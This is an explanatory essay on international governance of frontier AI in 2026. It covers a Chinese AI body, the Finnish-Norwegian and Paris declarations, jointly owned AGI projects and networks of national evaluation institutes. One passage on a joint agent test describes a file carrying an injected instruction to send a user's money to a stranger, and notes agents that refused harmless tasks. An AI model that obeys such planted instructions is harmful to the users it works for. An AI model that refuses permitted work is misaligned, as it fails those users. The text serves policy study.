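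According to Xinhua, the Shanghai-based organisation is to promote cooperation and keep AI "beneficial, safe and fair", but the account mentions no inspections, binding standards or penalties. Critics can fairly ask whether it would ever criticise a Chinese laboratory, just as they can ask whether an agency that depends on the United States would criticise an American one. A more practical worry is that two organisations with different standards would let a developer choose the easier one, as shipowners do when they choose where to register their ships. But many of the signatories will use Chinese models whatever Western governments think, and this organisation may be their only way to ask how safe those models are.

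### The call from Finland and Norway

On 21 September 2026, the same day as the UN panel's brief, Finland's president Alexander Stubb and Norway's prime minister Jonas Gahr Støre launched an appeal that combines several of these tasks. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) asks companies to accept mandatory testing before release and independent evaluation, and asks governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. It also asks UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI crosses agreed capability thresholds.

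Leaders or ministers of 20 countries signed at the launch, including those of Germany, Canada, Australia, Spain, the Netherlands, Singapore, South Africa, Kenya and the United Arab Emirates. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, also signed. Neither the United States nor China signed. Britain, France, Japan and India were also missing a day later, when *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) put the count at 21 countries. UN Secretary-General António Guterres welcomed the appeal.

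The American absence was no surprise, because a year earlier Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, had told the Security Council that the United States rejected "centralized control and global governance of AI". China's absence is harder to explain, given *Qiushi*'s warnings, but China had just helped to found its own organisation. Joining that organisation does not rule out supporting the Finnish and Norwegian text, which Kazakhstan's president signed two months after his country joined.

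The newest idea in the appeal is to convene states when AI capability reaches a threshold. This has a practical advantage, because governments could agree on a meeting more easily than on a limit. Someone would have to measure capability before release, which again raises the problem of access to models. The meeting would also have to happen quickly, because open-weight models catch up so fast that a conference that took a year to arrange would be pointless. The demand for testing carries a risk too, since requiring more tests without a rule on how to isolate them could lead to more break-ins like those of 2026.

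The main result so far is a declaration that nine governments and nine companies signed in Paris on 9 November. Britain, France and Japan joined this time, as did OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral and Hugging Face. In Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), the signatories promised to work towards a common framework for evaluation, publish non-sensitive results in a standard format and share information on serious incidents. They also recognised that laws should settle who is responsible for large-scale damage, including across borders.

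The developers committed to have mechanisms for shutting down models within their control, even during training and internal use, which goes further than the EU's AI Act clearly does. But Google, Meta, SpaceX and every Chinese developer did not sign, and neither did the United States or China, the two most important host states. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the French safety group CeSIA said the text lacked teeth. CeSIA is right about enforcement, because the declaration leaves oversight to national authorities, so an American company that broke its word would answer only to a government that had not signed. The declaration also retreats from September's language about an institution, since its signatories would only explore whether "a cooperation mechanism would help".

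Britain plans to raise the subject at the G20, which it will chair in 2027, according to Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l'IA* (2026). Its prime minister, Andy Burnham, has said he wants to broker a global agreement there. Unlike the Paris meeting, the G20 includes both the United States and China, but it works by consensus, so either could block an agreement.

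## Could states own frontier AI jointly?

A group of countries could jointly own a frontier AI developer, as Intelsat's members owned its satellites. This is the most direct international version of the utility model, because the owners can set prices, choose customers and stop a dangerous test themselves, whereas an international agency would have to supervise companies that others own. If Canada were a member, a Toronto hospital that lost access to its AI model could complain to a government with a vote on the matter. A hospital in Kenya could do that only if Kenya were also a member, even though an accident might harm it either way.

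### An Intelsat for AGI

Several plans for joint ownership concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do almost any economically useful task as well as people can. In 2025, Hadshar and the philosopher William MacAskill proposed an "Intelsat for AGI". They chose Intelsat as a model because it worked quickly and combined American control with some real influence for allies. MacAskill worked out a detailed version in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026).

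The project would have nine founding members. Five of them (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) already share intelligence, and the other four (the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany) host essential parts of the chip industry. MacAskill leaves Taiwan out of the founding group, despite its chip factories, to improve the chance that China will join later. The project would hire one or more companies, such as Anthropic or OpenAI, to build its models. Members would ban anyone else from using more than 10²⁷ operations to train a model without the project's approval. That limit is about 50 times Epoch AI's estimate of the computation used to train GPT-4.

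The United States would own 52% of the shares and the other eight founders 15% between them. Other countries and companies could buy 23%. The last 10% would go to all countries "in good standing", meaning those that had not broken the training limit or attacked a member. The United States could settle ordinary questions alone. Major decisions, such as when to release a model or what values to train into it, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of six of the nine founders.

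The United States could meet the two-thirds threshold by itself, because companies could buy shares but not vote. If companies bought the whole 23%, only 77% of the shares would carry votes, and the United States would have 52 of those 77 points, or 67.5%. Only the condition requiring the founders' agreement would then restrain it, and MacAskill's draft treaty text leaves that condition out. MacAskill expects many of the specifics to be wrong, and this one would be easy to fix.

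Countries that stayed outside but kept to the limit would get cheap, restricted access to the models, a share of the profits and a promise that members would not use AI to violate their sovereignty. Countries that broke the limit would lose all AI-related trade. Half of the reserved 10% would go to countries in equal shares and half in proportion to population, so if every country qualified, China would get about 0.9% of the profits and Kenya about 0.06%. On profits of $100 billion a year, Kenya would receive about $60 million, or roughly a dollar per person.

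### A laboratory or a company for the middle powers

Other plans leave the United States out. CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva that 12 European countries founded in 1954, is the usual precedent for a shared research centre. In *Building CERN for AI*, Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues (2025) propose a centre that would study how AI models work and how to make them reliable, then build large models using the most promising methods. EU countries and close partners such as Britain, Switzerland and Canada would control it, with advice from two boards of independent experts. The plan would cost €30–35 billion over three years.

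The precedent for a commercial project is Airbus, the aircraft maker that European governments created around 1970 to compete with Boeing. Tan, Jackson and colleagues (2025), in *Airbus for AI*, want countries such as Canada, Japan, France and Singapore to combine their national laboratories and companies into one "Public AI Company". It would handle pre-training, the expensive first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. Each country's organisation would then adapt the model to local languages and run it in local data centres. Taylor and Tan, in *Public AI is the new multilateralism*, add that the company should give away its basic models as "utility-grade infrastructure". They cite Apertus, an open Swiss model that data centres in Switzerland, Austria, Norway, Singapore and Australia have helped to run.

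Tan and colleagues suggest that the national organisations could become regulated utilities. They would have to offer everyone affordable access and would earn a regulated return on their computing centres. Since AI equipment ages quickly, customers might have to pay for it within two or three years. Recovering the cost of a $1 billion computing centre over three years would add about $333 million a year to the required revenue, compared with $100 million a year over ten years. The paper also suggests a small levy on revenue to pay for independent safety audits, much as electricity companies pay for NERC.

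European governments have started a smaller project, a public-private research initiative called EFAI, which the French presidency announced on 2 December 2026 (Élysée, *L'Europe lance EFAI*, 2026). Seven countries are taking part. Private partners have promised €800 million over five years, and public partners will contribute computing time, according to Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle* (2026). Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* puts the initial funding at more than €1 billion and expects work to start in the second quarter of 2027. The launch came about eight months after the planned late-March date reported in Bertuzzi's *Europe's planned pioneering AI lab attracts backing of 30 researchers* (2026).

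Some scientists worry that Europe will use CERN's name without copying what made it work. Hoos and Irgens, in *The European Commission is playing with words*, complained that the Commission's plans fell far short of CERN. They want a single, independent centre with stable public funding, according to CESAER's *Europe needs a pan-European research centre for artificial intelligence* (2026).

### Shares for foreigners

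The philosopher Nick Bostrom has proposed a less dramatic form of joint ownership, called open global investment. Private companies would keep building AI under the host state's safety rules, but would have to let foreign governments and individuals buy shares. *Open global investment comparisons and critique* summarises the case for it. Property law already protects shareholders, so governments would not have to invent a new institution. Foreigners who expected to profit from a company's success would also have less reason to race against it or sabotage it. Bostrom presents the idea as a workable compromise for the next few years, not as a way to govern AI far more capable than people.

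The table compares the four plans.

| | Intelsat for AGI | CERN for AI | Airbus for AI | Open global investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Who owns it** | Nine founding countries, then other countries and companies | Member countries, through an EU body | National laboratories and companies with public support | Private and public investors around the world |
| **Who votes** | Countries, by shares, with 52% for the United States | Member countries | Still to be decided | Shareholders, within the host state's rules |
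| **Who gets access** | Members, and outsiders on restricted terms | Members, with sensitive technology kept to an inner tier | Anyone, for the basic models | Customers, if the host state allows it |
| **What happens to outsiders** | Benefits if they respect the training limit, no AI trade if they don't | They may be able to join a lower tier later | They can use the open models | They can buy shares |
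| **How it should reduce risk** | A monopoly gives the project time to slow down | Research makes AI more reliable | No single country or company dominates | Rivals have less reason to race |

### A monopoly or one more competitor?

None of these projects would by itself stop others from building frontier AI, so unless governments also banned outside training, a joint project could add another team to the race. In the racing model of Armstrong and colleagues, five teams with *μ* = 2 and an enmity of 0.5 have a 20% chance of disaster when no team knows any team's ability. A sixth team raises this to 33%. If joint ownership also reduced every team's enmity to 0.4, the chance would fall to 17%. Foreign shareholdings might reduce enmity, but a company that middle powers set up to escape dependence on the United States and China probably would not.

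The Airbus plan also involves a trade-off between success and safety. If its open models stayed well behind the frontier, they would add little danger, because people can already download better ones from Chinese developers. If they caught up, anyone could download a frontier model and remove its safeguards. The CERN plan could reduce risk without building the most capable models, since one excellent laboratory might discover a safety method that every developer could use. Its large models would still need the same precautions as any other developer's.

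MacAskill wants the project to have at least a temporary monopoly, so that it can pause for a few months at a dangerous point without being overtaken. It would get its lead partly by paying for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than companies would otherwise attempt. MacAskill accepts that this would bring AGI sooner, in return for more control over the later stages. The trade-off is risky because governments would be under pressure to earn back the hundreds of billions of dollars they had spent, and the United States could decide alone whether to pause, unless the pause counted as a major decision.

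A monopoly would also need China's cooperation, since Chinese developers are only months behind. The plan improves on current American policy by offering China advanced chips if it joins. But China would have to stop its own frontier training and submit to a body in which the United States had most of the votes. The threatened loss of AI trade would add little to the chip controls China already faces.

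*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) sets out a more gradual route to a US-led partnership with allies. The partners would run a pilot project, invest more in it as they learned from the results, and then absorb the remaining projects. They would seek agreements with adversaries only after that. Starting with a pilot would let governments abandon a bad design early, but the partnership would compete with the other projects until it absorbed them.

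### Would the United States accept it?

MacAskill argues that the project would give the United States a monopoly that it largely controlled, while allies shared the cost and guaranteed its supply of chips. He expects the largest training run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade if current trends continue. The United States would contribute at least $520 billion of that, instead of paying for the whole run alone.

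Allies would also have more to bargain with than they did over satellites, because the United States depends on foreign suppliers for its most advanced chips. MacAskill suggests that allies could threaten to withhold supplies, close their markets or build a rival project. He admits that such demands are "far outside the current realm of likelihood", but thinks governments would behave differently if they believed AGI was close and feared losing all influence. He thinks American leaders are more likely to see AI as a very important technology, comparable to electricity, than to expect an intelligence explosion. If they do see it that way, they would have less reason to share control.

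Private companies are a further obstacle. The American government had developed much of the satellite technology itself, but companies own the leading AI models and almost all the chips. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency preserving choice between the United States and China* puts the expected capital spending of Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle above $700 billion in 2026. If training outside the project were banned, these companies would need its permission to use their own data centres for the largest models. Some might welcome a contract from the project, but most would fight the ban. Open global investment would be easier for them to accept, and governments could probably set it up in months.

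Middle powers don't need American consent to start a project of their own, but they have much less money. EFAI's initial funding is about what the five companies spend in a day. Even the CERN plan's budget, at some €11 billion a year, would equal only around 2% of the companies' combined budget. Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* argues that such countries could still pool pre-training and concentrate on research that doesn't depend on matching the companies' scale. It also argues that there is a market for reliable AI in industries that need control over the systems they use.

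Tan and colleagues would begin even more modestly, with ten people spending three months on a product based on existing open models. They say that national politics and corporate lobbying can spoil a joint project's product, as happened with Gaia-X, a European cloud computing project, and that unsteady funding delayed the ITER fusion reactor. They would therefore avoid permanent national quotas and agree in advance on how to close the company if it failed.

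In *The Moonshot*, the policy analyst Anton Leicht argues that a country that wants real independence must compete at the frontier, and calls anything less "sovereignty theatre". For the near term, Leicht favoured a trade in a June interview, *Anton Leicht on how middle powers avoid losing everything*, in which middle powers would quickly build data centres and offer the capacity to American AI companies in return for access to every model on sale in the United States. Leicht would make these deals with the companies because other disputes too easily upset agreements with the American government. These deals would be much cheaper than a joint laboratory, but a contract with Anthropic would not have overridden the American order that shut down Fable 5 in June 2026.

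### Sharing secrets among the members

That order also raises doubts about whether the United States would share sensitive technology with its partners. It shut out even citizens of the other eight countries on MacAskill's list. Intelsat faced a milder version of this problem when American export rules made it hard to get technical information from military satellite systems. MacAskill and Hadshar acknowledge that AGI would matter far more to armed forces than satellites did. They suggest giving full access to a few trusted founders and less to everyone else. The CERN plan has similar tiers of access.

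Even trusted members could let a model leak. If each of the nine founders held a complete copy and had an independent 2% chance each year of letting it leak, the chance of at least one leak would be 1 − 0.98⁹, or about 17% a year. MacAskill would instead encrypt the parameters and divide them among the founders, if this proves technically possible, so that at least six would have to agree before anyone could use the model. A thief would then need to steal the shares of six founders.

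This protects a stored model better than a running one. Chips need the parameters to run the model, so someone who controls the data centre may find a way to copy them. It also doesn't stop a researcher from taking ideas to another laboratory. Open global investment avoids much of the problem, because shareholders don't need to see a model's parameters.

### Who would control the owners?

In most utility regulation, the company and its regulator are separate. Under joint ownership, the same governments would collect the profits, write the safety rules and decide when to stop the project. If it also had a monopoly, no rival could expose its mistakes or offer customers an alternative.

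AGI could make this concentration of power much more dangerous. A would-be dictator has always needed soldiers, officials and police, who can refuse to obey. AI that could do their jobs would remove that protection. In Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?*, Hadshar and Tom Davidson thought it very unclear whether centralising development would be good overall, but tentatively guessed that it would be bad because it would concentrate power. A single project might combine Western computing power and extend the West's lead over China, leaving more time for precautions, but it might also alarm China into moving faster.

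MacAskill shares the concern and says it is one of the main reasons for hesitating between an international project and well-regulated private companies. But he argues that a coalition would be safer than a purely American government project, because each member would fear domination by the others and insist on checks. His plan places half of the computing power outside the United States and gives the leaders of every founding country access to switches that shut down the data centres. These switches would help only if the American government could not disable the ones on its own territory after seizing the data centres there.

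Forethought's *AGI and World Government* considers whether the first AGI project could become something close to a world government. It recommends a coalition of democracies under a temporary agreement that offers outsiders major benefits and credible promises to respect their sovereignty. MacAskill's draft would require a permanent agreement to replace it within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. Intelsat's members did renegotiate, but they all expected the American lead in satellites to shrink. A country that controlled AGI might instead become stronger each year and have less reason to give anything up.

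Open global investment would spread ownership more widely, but shareholders don't necessarily get much say over safety. Norway's sovereign wealth fund owns about 1% of Microsoft and of Google's parent company, yet Norway's prime minister had to appeal publicly for control of frontier AI. Shareholders also profit when a company saves money on precautions that protect strangers. The computer scientist Wei Dai objects that the plan would reward laboratory leaders and early investors for increasing the risk of catastrophe. Bostrom replies that governments don't currently tax people for creating such risks, and that punishing them afterwards for following today's incentives might be unwise. He would allow higher taxes on AI profits, though not close to 100%. This reply addresses fairness better than safety, because an investor who expects to keep most of the gains still has a reason to hurry.

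Governments could limit a joint monopoly's power with a rule like the one that kept railways out of the coal business. The project would do only the pre-training, and competing companies would turn its models into products. It could not favour its own applications or use its models to influence elections, and customers could still choose between suppliers. But the project would hold the world's most capable raw model, so its members would need inspectors inside it to make sure nobody was using that model in secret.

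## Would a network of national bodies do better than one agency?

Neither a jointly owned developer nor a powerful agency can start work until many governments agree on its design. Elinor Ostrom thought it was a mistake to wait for such agreements. In "Polycentric Systems for Coping with Collective Action and Global Environmental Change" (2010), she recommended polycentric governance, in which several overlapping authorities each make their own rules. For example, a city can insulate its buildings and a province can cap emissions from its power stations while diplomats are still negotiating a global target.

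Lower fuel bills or cleaner air partly offset the cost of many such measures. Authorities that try different policies can copy the ones that work, and people who have seen others keep small promises are more willing to make larger ones. Ostrom acknowledged that polluters may move to places with weaker rules and that some governments will free-ride. Her earlier research on American police suggested that the right size for an agency depends on the task. Small and medium-sized departments usually did at least as well as large ones at patrols, while larger units suited crime laboratories and radio dispatch.

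The argument applies only partly to AI. A city that insulates a thousand houses reduces emissions without anyone else's approval. But if Kenya tests an American model and finds a dangerous flaw, the model is no safer until its developer or the American government acts on the result.

### The internet's example

Komaitis (2026), in *AI Governance Needs an Internet-Style Network, Not a Global Overseer*, points out that no single organisation runs the internet. One organisation writes technical standards, regional registries hand out numerical addresses, and another body coordinates domain names. Internet security developed in a similar way. In 1988 a self-copying program, the Morris worm, disrupted much of the internet, and the response was chaotic. An American coordination centre opened soon afterwards, but it did not become a world authority. Companies, universities and governments set up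 their own response teams, and in 1990 a forum called FIRST began connecting them.

Komaitis wants national AI evaluators to develop like this, with common standards so that a test in Nairobi can be compared with one in London. A researcher in Nairobi may also notice dangers that one in California would miss. Komaitis supports the testing that Finland and Norway called for in September, but is wary of the new institution they suggested.

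The comparison with the internet is imperfect because an incident-response team usually works for the owner of a network, who can repair it, while an AI evaluator may need the developer's permission even to run a test. Companies also largely follow internet standards without being forced to, because a company that ignores them cannot exchange data with others, but a model with poor safeguards still works. Komaitis accepts that AI is far more concentrated than the internet and asks for controlled access to models, but somebody has to make developers grant it.

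Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues (2025), in *Network architecture for global AI policy*, defend a "network of networks" on broader grounds. If one body stalls, another can carry on, and overlapping efforts serve as natural experiments. They concede that the internet's engineers had to add security and privacy protections later. This concession is serious for AI because developers can't add safeguards to stolen copies of a model.

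Political scientists call a set of overlapping institutions with none in charge a regime complex. The climate regime complex includes the UN convention, development banks and a coalition of cities. Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) expects something similar for AI. Governments could vary the membership by subject and begin with promises instead of treaties. The paper also warns of gaps, duplication and governments setting up rival bodies when they dislike the existing ones. China's new organisation in Shanghai could turn out to be a rival of this kind.

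### Ten institutes and three joint tests

Governments already have a network of evaluators, founded in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. In December 2025 it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States, but not China or India.

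The members have published three joint tests. According to Singapore AISI, the pilot ran one model on two testing programs, Moonshot and Inspect, and compared the results. The next exercise tested how well models follow safety rules in different languages, as described in the Australian government's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025).

The third exercise, in July 2025, tested agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks. The institutes gave two models simulated tools and set them tasks in nine languages (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026, *International Joint Testing Exercise*). Some tasks were openly malicious, such as finding a fake passport. Others were harmless, but a file the agent had to read contained an instruction to send the user's money to a stranger. On average, the larger model passed about 46% of the tasks and the smaller one 23%. These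 figures partly reflect competence rather than safety, because an agent that refused a harmless task also failed.

The exercise was meant mainly to improve testing methods rather than to rank models, and it exposed some problems with those methods. Two other AI models scored the agents' behaviour and disagreed with human scorers on 15% to 41% of tasks, depending on the judge and the language. They were usually too lenient, and were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. In a separate set of hacking problems, the institutes varied the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's answers are. Raising it made one model significantly worse and left the other unaffected, so two institutes that chose different settings could disagree about which model was better at hacking.

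Participation was uneven. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) traced what each institute did in all three exercises. The institutes that led an exercise also ran the models. Kenya wrote ten new fraud tasks for the third exercise and helped to analyse the results, but there is no record of Kenya or Canada running a model in any of the three. Canada is a wealthy country, so national income does not fully explain the pattern. The records do not show whether either country wanted a larger role. A country that cannot run a test itself will find it hard to check a result it doubts. Adan and colleagues want every participant to have direct access to the models and to lead part of the work. They found no joint test published after July 2025.

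The network has since concentrated on guidance. AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* reports that members agree evaluators should state their purpose, explain their methods and report uncertainty, but had not settled how much to publish when a method could help an attacker. Members completed their first best-practice document around the time of a meeting in Seoul in July 2026. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists the document's topics: choosing objectives and benchmarks, making results comparable, drawing out a model's full ability, and running and recording tests. Isolating the test machines is not among them. The 2025 tasks on fraud and leaked information used simulated tools, which helped to avoid real harm, but in July 2026 AISI's own tests led to attacks on a real software project.

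Most members are testing bodies with no power to make rules, so the network is not yet polycentric governance in Ostrom's sense. The EU's AI Office is the main exception. Elsewhere, access to models usually depends on the developer's consent. In June 2026, for example, South Korea became the fourth country to sign a security partnership with OpenAI (IANS, *S. Korea 4th country to forge AI security alliance with OpenAI*, 2026). The American government's own tests of models' hacking ability are also voluntary, Stanciuc reported in August (*US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*, 2026).

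### What the Paris signatories promised

The Paris declaration of 9 November 2026 names the network as a way to make test methods and results more comparable. The governments that signed are Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. The companies are Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia.

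The list of signatories and the wording both changed as the text circulated. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) names only six governments but ten companies, including Japan's Sakana AI, and remains open to other signatories. It calls for urgent progress on transparency, incident reporting and risk management. Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) adds verification.

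The signatories agreed to create a public repository that could hold testing tools and risk assessments. They want a common way to classify incidents and rapid alerts that build on existing cybersecurity arrangements. Governments promised confidential channels for whistleblowers.

The declaration's most useful idea is to share information about early signs of serious harm as well as the harm itself. In 1977 such a warning from the Davis-Besse nuclear plant might have prevented the accident at Three Mile Island. But the signatories only "recognize the value" of sharing this information. Developers will support independent testing "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices", according to the text on Government.nl, so a company that allows little testing now could comply without allowing more. The declaration sets no deadlines and, as Stanciuc notes, no shared limits on risk.

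Only four of the network's ten members (Britain, Canada, France and Japan) are on the list. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the discussions for the United States but did not sign.

### The case for one centre

Peter Cihon, Matthijs Maas and Luke Kemp compared the two designs in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (2020). They argued that a single body would have more political weight and would spare governments the cost of attending many forums, which matters most to small countries. It could also deter forum shopping, in which governments take an issue to whichever body suits them. In the 1980s, for example, the United States and other rich countries moved the main negotiations on patents and copyright into trade talks. They got rules that were backed by trade penalties and stricter than the UN's intellectual property agency was likely to produce.

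Companies could also shop around for approval. Suppose ten national institutes certified models and every country accepted any of their certificates. If each institute had an independent 10% chance of wrongly passing a dangerous model, a developer that submitted such a model to all ten would have a 65% chance of getting at least one certificate (1 − 0.9¹⁰). A single agency, or a rule that one refusal counts everywhere, would prevent this.

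A voluntary network also has little power to punish anyone. If a developer hides an accident, the network can criticise the developer or stop inviting it to meetings. American nuclear operators took their peers' criticism seriously partly because a regulator could close their plants.

The need for a central body seems clearest in an emergency. Chatham House finds no international institution well suited to handling a global AI crisis. It says the UN lacks the necessary speed and technical skill, and that its reliance on consensus tends to weaken what governments agree. National bodies also have far less money than the biggest private laboratories, which spend more in a week than the £100 million Britain gave its institute for its first two years.

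But a central body is of little use in an emergency if governments ignore it. When the World Health Organization declared Covid-19 an international emergency on 30 January 2020, it advised against restricting travel, and many governments restricted it anyway.

Cihon, Maas and Kemp also warned that a central institution can be slow and hard to reform, and may have to weaken its rules to attract members. Forum shopping can even help, as it did in the 1990s when arms talks that required consensus failed to ban anti-personnel landmines, and Canada and other governments negotiated a ban elsewhere. Cihon and colleagues concluded that a well-designed central body could be worthwhile, but that getting stuck with a bad one might be worse than fragmentation.

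### One incident under three designs

Suppose an American company sells access to a model that runs on the company's own servers. Criminals find a way to make the model break into hospital record systems, and they use it in Germany, Kenya and Brazil. A hospital in Nairobi is the first to lose its records.

Under the present network, Kenya's institute could alert the other nine members. It might be unable to confirm the cause, but Britain's AISI probably could, if it already had access to the model. The EU could order the company to restrict the model in Europe, which would help Germany. Brazil does not belong to the network and might learn of the danger from the news. The American government could force the company to switch the model off, as it did with Fable 5, but harm in Nairobi would not oblige it to. If the company accepted the evidence, it might fix the flaw for everyone within days.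 If it disputed the evidence, Kenya could ban the service, but criminals could still reach it through a connection in another country.

If a central agency had binding powers, every member would report to the same office, so its staff might see the pattern sooner. They could test the model without asking permission and order the company to suspend it for, say, 72 hours. Hospitals that used the model for defence would lose it too, and a false alarm would interrupt service worldwide. The agency would have these powers only if the United States had granted them in advance, and American officials have rejected that kind of central control.

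**National regulators with a shared duty.** Canada and the United States already share standards for their electricity grid, and each country enforces them itself. Host states could pass matching laws on AI. If accredited institutes in two countries confirmed a serious danger, the host's regulator would have to suspend the model while it investigated. For a model hosted in the United States, an American official would still give the order, which might make the arrangement easier for the country to accept. The regulator could refuse, but it would be breaking its own country's law.

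If the company had published the model's parameters, no regulator could recall it under any of these designs. Hospitals would have to repair their software before criminals attacked, so the speed of the warning would matter more than the power to give orders.

More evaluators make it more likely that somebody notices a danger. If four evaluators each have an independent 70% chance of spotting it, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.3⁴, or 99%. Containing the danger can be harder, because one weak regulator may be enough to let it continue. Suppose companies in four countries run copies of a dangerous model, and each country's regulator has an independent 70% chance of stopping the companies there. The chance that all four regulators succeed is 0.7⁴, or 24%.

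A network is better than one agency at noticing danger only if its evaluators make different mistakes. Common standards make their results comparable, but if all ten institutes rely on the same lenient AI judge, they will tend to miss the same failures in Kiswahili.

### Where a network needs the law

The table separates what a voluntary network can do from what requires legal power.

| Task | What a voluntary network can do | What needs binding authority |
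|---|---|---|
| **Testing** | Agree on methods, train evaluators and compare results | Test a model whose developer refuses |
| **Warning** | Pass on what its members choose to report | Require companies and governments to report |
| **Investigating** | Piece events together from victims' records | Obtain the developer's records |
| **Stopping a model** | Advise the developer or its host state | Order a suspension |
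| **Punishing** | Criticise or expel a member | Impose fines, withdraw licences or restrict trade |

Sharing warnings also requires some central body, even if it cannot give orders. Ten institutes can keep in touch directly because they form only 45 pairs, but the 193 UN members form 18,528. A legal duty to report would help, though officials can still be slow. EU countries, for example, must immediately report serious risks from food through a shared alert system. In June 2017 Belgium's food agency learned that eggs might contain fipronil, an insecticide, but it did not send an alert until 20 July.

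National governments can make international standards binding. The Basel Committee, a group of bank supervisors, has written common standards since 1974 that have no legal force of their own. In 1988 it recommended that banks hold capital equal to at least 8% of their assets, weighted by risk, and more than 100 countries eventually wrote versions of this into their own rules. Governments could do the same with the AI network's standards, starting with a rule on isolating test machines.

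Uniform standards can also lead many institutions to make the same mistake. The Basel standards let banks hold little capital against highly rated mortgage securities, and in 2008 many banks suffered heavy losses on these securities at the same time. National AI regulators could adopt common minimum standards and still pay some evaluators to look for dangers that the standard tests miss.
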